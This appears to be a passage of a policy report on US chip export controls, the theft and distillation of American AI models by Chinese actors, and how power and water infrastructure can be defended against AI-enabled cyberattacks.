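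By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Of these, 75,000 were for Alibaba. Four months later, three US agencies accused it of distilling American models.

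Many of the approved chips never arrived. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Chinese officials reportedly fear hidden weaknesses in the chips, which have to pass through US territory, and want companies to buy Chinese-made chips instead (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Nvidia then ended the shipments without giving a reason, after selling China $2.4 billion worth of chips from that generation in one quarter (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

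Several large Chinese internet companies still obtained about 10,000 H200s each. If weights fill 70% of each chip's 141 gigabytes of memory, at one byte per weight, 10,000 H200s could hold about 900 copies of a trillion-weight model. So China has enough chips for hackers to run a stolen model.

### Smuggled chips

In October 2025 a Houston company, Hao Global, and its founder pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Cipher Brief reports that they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s in about eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If all of them reached China, they could run nearly 300 copies of a trillion-weight model.

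The allegations about DeepSeek are larger and less certain. The Information reported in December 2025 that smugglers were setting up data centres in Southeast Asia, waiting for inspectors to certify them, then dismantling them and carrying the Blackwell servers into China. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells.

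A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* later found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwells. These patterns can identify the type of chip but not its location, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers used Blackwells despite the controls, but weaker evidence of smuggling.

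### Rented chips

When Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought the chips and rented out time on them. The think tank IFP estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting overseas and another 7% from smuggling, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

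BIS tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't supply it, the law presumes the exporter knew. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that file monthly reports.

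National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the threshold. A data centre could therefore rent 757 to Chinese customers without triggering it. That may be a small number for training a model, but it is enough to run 42 copies of a trillion-weight model. At 5,000 tokens a second each, those copies could process about 18 billion tokens a day. The Artex campaign used about 1.4 billion tokens to plan one intrusion, so the threshold would leave enough chips available to plan about 13 such intrusions a day.

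Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, because the rule doesn't apply to chips that have never been exported. An intelligence agency would be foolish to load stolen weights onto an American company's servers, but a developer could use those servers to train a model with stolen techniques. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models, but the Biden administration left office without adopting the proposal.

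BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of its new rule. It used to advise companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power, and that Congress has not passed it.

### The attempt to control weights

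The US government has tried only once to control the export of model weights as such. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which was mainly about how many chips each country could buy. It also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That takes about three months on 30,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with easier terms for those from the United States and close allies.

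The rule exempted weights that their developer had published, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. This made sense because a licence can't protect a file that anyone can download. But it also meant that each stronger open model would shrink the set of models the rule covered. Training compute is also only a rough guide to danger, since a developer could use better data and techniques to build a good hacking model below the threshold.

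In May 2025, two days before most of the diffusion rule's requirements were to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The November 2026 rule removed it from the regulations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that 4E091, the category that covered model weights, is gone as well. The new rule controls chips and access to them but does not replace the control on weights.

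Even a fully enforced diffusion rule would not have stopped a spy from copying weights from a server in California, which was already a crime. The rule relied on licensing, which works on companies that want to obey the law, have a business to lose and keep records that officials can inspect.

Licence conditions could still reduce theft. Developers store copies of their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there, and each copy is another target. A licence could require the foreign site to meet RAND's SL3 or SL4, let government teams test it, and report any breach within days. Similarly, the diffusion rule let foreign data centres get general permission to import American chips if they met security standards. The November rule removed that arrangement too.

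Conditions of this kind would help only with copies held abroad. The government would need a different law to impose the same standards on the developers' own data centres in the United States, which hold the newest models.

### Penalties for distillation

When Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, he promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* mentions no penalties for the distillers.

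Just Security, which wants penalties, proposes three stages:

1. BIS would put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on the Entity List, so that anyone who wanted to sell them American technology would need a licence that BIS would normally refuse.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities. American cloud companies would have to stop selling the three companies computing power for training, and the government could freeze the assets of individuals who ran the campaigns.
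3. If the distillation continued, the government would impose full sanctions on the companies, and could penalise foreign cloud companies that kept serving them.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that BIS had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October 2026. But BIS had listed Z.ai, under the name Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The listing may have slowed the company by limiting its access to American chips, but Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 nineteen months later.

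Listed companies can also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries, and some have done so within weeks. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, then suspended the extension under the trade truce with China. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the date the extension was due to take effect again.

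### Prosecution

Under American law, stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Stealing one to benefit a foreign government is a separate crime, economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years per count. Linwei Ding faced up to 175 years in prison but was sentenced to less than one year after the judge threw out the espionage counts.

The case shows how hard it is to prove a link to Beijing, even when the defendant is within reach of an American court. An intelligence officer in China is out of reach unless he travels to a country that will extradite him. Prosecution therefore mainly deters insiders, who have homes and families in the United States. Stealing weights would be easier to prosecute than distilling a model from its answers, which may not count as trade secrets. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington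 think tank, urged Congress to make it a crime to distil a model in deliberate breach of its terms of service. Such a law would be just as hard to enforce against defendants in China.

### What Congress may add

Congress is close to tightening the chip export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The three bills gained support after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that a former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

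The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act targets smuggling and that the Match Act would make American allies stop selling chipmaking machines to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed.

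| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips | In force since January 2026 |
| Limits on renting chips abroad, with customer checks | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Export control on model weights | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposed |
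| Identity checks on foreign customers of American clouds | Proposed in January 2024 |
| Identity checks on customers of AI models | Recommended by US agencies, voluntary |
| Entity listings and sanctions for distillation | Proposed by outside experts; no listings by mid-October |
| Sanctions on Ding's company and its alleged backers | In force since October 2026 |
| Laws against trade secret theft and economic espionage | In force |

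*US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026) describes another package of four bills, which Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August 2026 to tighten export controls and protect American technology from spies. One bill would require an annual public assessment of China's AI, including attempts to acquire intellectual property illegally. This could improve the thin evidence on theft, though officials would probably put the best evidence in a classified annex.

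### Whether controls preserve the lead

Supporters of export controls argue that computing power is the main thing keeping China behind. A Federal Reserve analysis in October 2025 put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five to one. If that ratio holds, an American developer could run about five times as many copies of a model as a Chinese thief with the same weights.

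Reactions to the November rule suggest that the controls hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6% the next day. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia, however, expected other customers to buy the chips. But IFP's estimates imply that China would keep about 60% of its expected computing power even if the United States ended all overseas renting and smuggling.

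The lead in chips also matters less in a cyberattack than in AI research, because an attacker with 300 copies may run short of stolen passwords, people to supervise the agents and knowledge of the plants before it runs short of chips.

### Whether controls encourage theft

Critics argue that a country that can't buy chips has more reason to steal what the chips produce, and they are probably right about the direction of the effect. Suppose stolen techniques cut the chips needed for a training run from 40,000 to 10,000. At $30,000 a chip, the theft saves $900 million. If controls triple what China pays for computing power, as Aschenbrenner estimated, it saves $2.7 billion. Stolen weights save the whole training run, so a shortage of training chips makes them more valuable too. A shortage of chips to run the model makes stolen weights less valuable, but hackers need few chips for that. The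 claim that controls make theft less valuable is therefore strongest for a state that wants to use the stolen model across its whole economy.

Just Security, although it favours controls, describes distillation as another way Chinese companies have adapted to them, after stockpiling, smuggling and renting abroad. The timing fits this account, since the campaigns that US agencies described go back to late 2024, two years after the first controls. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that American models had by then become worth copying.

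There is also evidence that theft doesn't depend on the controls. Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, five months before the first controls, and China was stealing industrial secrets decades before that. Relaxing the controls did not end the distillation either. The agencies' list of distilled models includes several that came out after Trump reopened H200 sales, though this is weak evidence because few of those chips had arrived. The controls probably add to an incentive to steal that was already strong enough, and repealing them probably would not persuade the Ministry of State Security to leave American developers alone.

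### Self-sufficiency and open models

Another objection is that China will develop its own substitutes for the chips it can't buy. Huawei has improved its AI chips considerably since the 2022 controls, though they remain behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials allowed H200 sales partly because they hoped a supply of good but older American chips would slow China's efforts. Trump made a similar argument in November, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the day MiniMax and Z.ai shares fell, shares in SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%.

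But Beijing then held up most of the H200s China could have bought, so the plan to slow China down by selling to it made little progress. China seems to want its own chips whether or not Washington sells to it. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong expects China to try to stop depending on the United States within two to three years, and says the restrictions have "accelerated" that timeline. The controls may therefore be speeding up a move toward independence that China would have made anyway. The Match Act is an attempt to slow that move, because Chinese factories still need foreign machines.

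The critics' claim about open-weight models is correct for models that already exist. No export control can take GLM-5.3 back from the people who have downloaded it. BIS controls can affect later models, since Z.ai and Moonshot need chips to train them, but they do not constrain a Chinese agency that is satisfied with today's open models.

### China's threatened countermeasures

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the November rule within a day, accusing the United States of abusing export controls and breaking an understanding between the two leaders. It promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

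Minerals would be the obvious choice. China had suspended until 27 November its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in electronics and weapons. Beijing could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse. It could also hold back rare earths, and American industry has little capacity to separate the heavy ones. Trump said the United States would have everything it needed in 10 months.

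Beijing also has reasons not to retaliate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that new limits on rare earths would destroy the trade truce, and that China needs Trump's goodwill to prevent further controls (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the Shenzhen summit did not mention chips. The week of the summit, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best chips. If it does, a Chinese state actor that steals a model in 2029 will have much better chips to run it on.

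## How infrastructure could be defended against AI-enabled attacks

Taking a water pump's controller off the internet helps whether the attacker's AI is stolen, distilled, downloaded for free or home-grown. It also helps against criminals and against hackers who use no AI. Better security at AI developers, by contrast, helps only if an attacker needs something the developers have, and chip controls help only if the attacker runs short of chips. The Artex attackers, for example, didn't need a stolen model, but their attack depended on old login keys that a Greek government body could have replaced.

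### Measures that work against any model

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separating OT from IT | An intruder in the office network moving on to the equipment | Connections that suppliers still need, and infected USB devices |
| Taking controllers off the internet | Attackers who scan for exposed devices | Attackers who come through the office network |
| Replacing unsupported devices | Attacks through flaws that the maker will never fix | New flaws in supported devices |
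| Strong authentication | The use of stolen or guessed passwords | Flaws that let an attacker skip the login |
| Practised manual operation | A computer failure turning into a loss of water or power | Long outages, and plants too complex to run by hand |
| Spare equipment and tested backups | Weeks or months of waiting for repairs | The first hours of an outage |

The strictest way to separate OT from IT is a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Managers can see the pressure in a pipe from the office, but an intruder in the office network can't send a command back. A more capable AI model doesn't help the intruder, because there is no return path. However, a diode also blocks remote maintenance, which a small utility may depend on a supplier's engineer to do. Such utilities usually rely on a firewall and a guarded entry point, which a skilled attacker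 may get through.

Removing exposed devices is cheaper, and it would have stopped most of the attacks on American water controllers in July 2026. AI-run attacks seem to use the same openings. In the same month, the security company Sysdig documented JADEPUFFER, the first known automated ransomware extortion. IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since seen a few similar intrusions, and that in all of them the attackers entered through public-facing services with known flaws. Unsupported devices can also help attackers hide, as when Volt Typhoon sent its traffic through hundreds of old small-office routers that their makers no longer updated.

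Strong authentication requires something besides a password, such as a physical key. It prevents over 99% of unauthorised access attempts, according to Microsoft's 2025 figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* (2025). But most of those attempts are crude. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025) reports that more than 97% of attacks on accounts consisted of guessing passwords. Strong authentication probably stops well under 99% of a state hacker's attempts, since a skilled intruder can steal a session from someone who has already logged in.

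Manual operation and spare equipment limit the damage after an attack succeeds. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff kept some plants running by hand, at lower output. Staff can restore a wiped computer from a backup in days, but the wait for a new transformer averaged about 120 weeks in 2024 and could reach 210 weeks for the largest, according to *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026). If an attack destroyed ten large transformers and utilities had six suitable spares, the other four sites might have to manage without replacements for up to four years.

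The Energy Department is offering $237 million to strengthen the domestic supply of grid components, including up to $50 million to refurbish and reuse equipment (T&D World's *DOE Launches $237M Grid SCALED Initiative to Boost Domestic Supply Chains* (2026)). Full applications are due in February 2027, so the money will do little to help anyone who needs a transformer next year.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

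Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The launch partners and other organisations that maintain important software, about 50 in all, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first weeks.

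Few of Project Glasswing's first partners ran infrastructure. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). Many of the new partners supplied software that other organisations depend on, which makes sense because fixing one product can protect hundreds of utilities.

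Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May:

- The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical.
- Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 91% were real and that 62% deserved the high or critical rating.
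- Anthropic had told the projects about 530 high or critical flaws.
- The projects had fixed 75 of those, or 14%.

That 14% is low partly because the count was early, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. If 62% of the 6,202 flaws are as serious as the model rated them, these projects had about 3,900 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed about 2% of them.

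OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Its scanning tool covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software judged that about 500,000 more had been fixed. The human-reviewed figure is safer to rely on. Both figures are higher than Anthropic's because they include companies fixing their own code, which is quicker than persuading volunteers to fix theirs.

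The part of Daybreak that helps open-source projects looks more like Glasswing. By early October, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 858 issues in 41 projects, 263 patches, and 143 patches accepted by maintainers. So about one issue in six had led to an accepted fix. Having experts write and test the patches probably helps, but the maintainers still have to review each one.

OpenAI divides Daybreak's users into two tiers. Most defenders get Blue, which offers a general model with fewer blocks on security work. Approved researchers can apply for Red, which includes a specialised hacking model. In OpenAI's own test, that model completed 95% of advanced hacking requests, compared with 2% for Blue's general model (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). A stolen Red account would be valuable to a spy. OpenAI checks users' identities and monitors their activity, and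 since September it has required individual users to log in with hardware keys.

Both companies sell security products, so they benefit when people believe defenders need frontier models. But outside reviewers confirmed that most of the flaws they checked were real.

The head start was shorter than Anthropic expected. In June it thought other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but by Anthropic's assessment GLM-5.3 reached that class in August. The power and water companies that joined Glasswing in June therefore had less than three months before anyone could download a similar model.

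### Getting a fix into a running plant

An AI model can find a software flaw in hours, but Anthropic says a fix for a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to produce. A power station or water plant then has to install the fix, and the supplier may first need to check that it won't disrupt the equipment. Restarting a controller can also stop whatever it controls. If no second controller can take over, the operator may wait for the next planned shutdown, which can be months away.

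The average number of unfixed flaws in a plant is

L = λ × W

where λ is the number of new flaws that affect the plant each year and W is the average time, in years, before it installs a fix. A plant that installs fixes at one shutdown a year waits six months on average. With 20 new flaws a year, it has about 10 open at any time (20 × 0.5). Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that AI had made them find flaws more than ten times as fast. If the same happened with industrial equipment, the plant would have about 100 open flaws, and it would need a shutdown every five weeks to get back to 10.

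The increase may not last, because old code contains a limited number of flaws and suppliers will eventually run out of easy ones. Many flaws also don't matter in a plant where attackers can't reach the affected device. But power stations can't shut down every five weeks, so their operators have to rely on separation and authentication while they wait.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Defenders can search their own code for flaws before they release it, which gives them an advantage. They have the source code, the original engineers and permission to run any test. They can also fix a flaw once for every user. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The library's maintainers have fixed it, so every new product that uses the current version is safe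 from that attack.

Attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a product has 100 serious flaws, its maker finds and fixes 90% of them, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the two searches are independent, each flaw has a 1% chance of being both unfixed and known to the attacker, and the chance that the attacker has at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the maker fixes 99% of the flaws, this falls to about 10%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from finding the last few flaws, which are probably the hardest.

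The searches are unlikely to be independent, though, because two copies of the same model will often find the same flaws. A maker who uses the model first should therefore leave fewer flaws for a later attacker to find with it than the formula suggests. An attacker with a stolen newer model would do better, because that model could find flaws the older one had missed. This is a good argument for giving defenders each new model before anyone else gets it.

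The argument is much weaker for old OT. A fix in wolfSSL protects a ten-year-old controller only if the controller's maker sends out an update and the utility installs it. If the maker has gone out of business, that update may never come. Until the controller is updated, the published fix may help attackers more than the utility, as with the Firefox exploits.

Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that attackers have the advantage in the short run. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2026) argues that AI strengthens both sides but expects attackers to benefit first. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's discovery to a working attack has fallen well below 24 hours, and that Microsoft expects known, unfixed flaws to pile up for several years. Between July 2025 and June 2026, attackers got in through public-facing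 applications in 24% of the intrusions Microsoft investigated, up from 15% a year earlier.

Microsoft sells security products, so it has a commercial incentive to emphasize the threat from AI, but parts of its report make AI seem less important. People still ran the most complex intrusions in most of the campaigns it observed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that AI had cut some stages of an attack from days to minutes without introducing new methods, and that Microsoft attributes much of the problem to accounts with more access than they need. The data in Microsoft's report end in June, before the release of GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra.

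The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is more hopeful. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), its director's testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, argues that defenders can use AI to find flaws, write patches, sort through alerts and rewrite old programs in safer languages. It also argues that Mythos Preview followed a long-standing trend, which would let defenders foresee new abilities and prepare. The main evidence for this is a test of general programming, but on AISI's hacking tasks, Mythos Preview was well above the trend.

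Meserole also told Congress that efforts to secure infrastructure would be ineffective without action against distillation. This is an overstatement, because a data diode works equally well against a distilled model. His organization's members would benefit commercially from restrictions on distillation, although he said he was not lobbying for any particular policy.

AI probably favours defenders where software updates itself within days, as browsers and phones do. It gives attackers the advantage where equipment is old, exposed to the internet and hard to update, as it is at many water plants and small electricity companies. Better models won't change this by themselves, because someone still has to install the fixes or disconnect the equipment.

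### The emergency order on grid equipment

On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, meaning large generators and high-voltage lines. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) warns that foreign-made equipment might contain hidden means of remote access. The order lets the energy secretary block purchases from suppliers with ties to certain foreign countries if the purchases pose an undue risk. It covers transformers, inverters, batteries and industrial controllers, along with their software and maintenance. The secretary can also make utilities isolate or replace equipment they already have, after considering whether secure replacements are available.

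Trump's ban on power equipment applies only to suppliers with ties to one of 24 countries, and China is the only one of these that sells the American power industry a wide range of equipment (Martin, *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, 2026). The Energy Department has to publish its rules by 24 December, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026).

Industry groups support the aim but object to judging equipment by where it comes from instead of what it can do (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). They have a commercial interest in cheap equipment, but the objection is reasonable. A simple Chinese capacitor with no network connection is less dangerous than an allied-made battery controller that contains Chinese parts and accepts commands over the internet. Derentz and colleagues point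 out that batteries, inverters and transformers from allies often contain Chinese parts.

The order deals with supply-chain sabotage, for which attackers need little help from AI. It would have done little against Volt Typhoon, which relied mostly on stolen passwords. It also excludes local distribution, although hackers caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout through regional distribution companies, and Littleton's utility is a distributor. The order could also slow recovery from an attack. Imports have historically supplied about 80% of large transformers in the United States, and utilities report paying four to six times what they paid for transformers before 2022. Banning some suppliers before others can replace them would lengthen the wait for spares.

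### Utilities that cannot pay

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve no more than 10,000 people. If a security specialist costs $150,000 a year, a town with 2,000 households would have to charge each one $75 a year to employ one. Meserole expects such places to become more attractive targets, because they used not to be worth a skilled hacker's time and AI agents now make them much less work to attack.

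OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months, and infrastructure operators and local governments can apply. If all of it went to water systems, each would get about $20,000. But the subsidy covers OpenAI's own products, and a small utility rarely has the source code of its controllers or staff who could fix it. Such a utility would benefit more from a person who finds its exposed devices, changes the default passwords and returns the next year to check.

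The federal government provides some of this help. CISA scans utilities' internet addresses for weaknesses for free, and the 2021 infrastructure law set aside $250 million over five years for the security of rural and municipal electric utilities. The same law created a $1 billion grant programme for state and local cybersecurity, but the programme's 2025 allocation was only about $92 million. CISA's workforce also fell from roughly 3,400 to 2,400 in 2025. That September, the agency stopped funding a centre that had given local governments free warnings and monitoring, and the centre now charges for membership.

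Regulation could make utilities do more to defend themselves, but the federal government has struggled to impose it on water systems. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and that the requirement would burden small systems. The agency withdrew it that October. In May 2024 the agency reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of an existing law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some still used default passwords. Stricter rules without funding would probably produce more violations, since many of these utilities already struggle to afford new pipes.

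### Where a dollar does more good

The choice between protecting utilities and protecting AI developers depends on how much of the danger comes from theft. Suppose 10% of the risk of a large attack depends on stolen weights or techniques. Security that halves the chance of theft would then remove 5% of the risk. Spending the same money on utilities would do more if it cut the total risk, from attacks using any model, by more than 5%. If stolen technology accounted for 60% of the risk, the same security would remove 30%, and spending on utilities would have to remove more than that.

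The lower share seems closer to the truth while anyone can download GLM-5.3. The share would rise if American developers pulled far ahead again, or if a new model could defeat safety systems that today's models can't.

AI developers are easier to protect than utilities because there are few of them. A billion dollars split among five companies would give each $200 million, enough to pay for serious engineering. The same amount split among water systems would give each $20,000, enough for a firewall and a few weeks of a consultant's time. Spending on utilities would achieve more if the government concentrated on the largest ones and on suppliers whose equipment hundreds of other utilities use.

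This comparison leaves out some benefits of protecting developers, since a thief could also use a stolen model for AI research or weapons. But a company that spends billions on computing power can pay for its own security, and a town with 2,000 households often can't. This is a good reason to spend public money on utilities first and make developers pay to protect their models.
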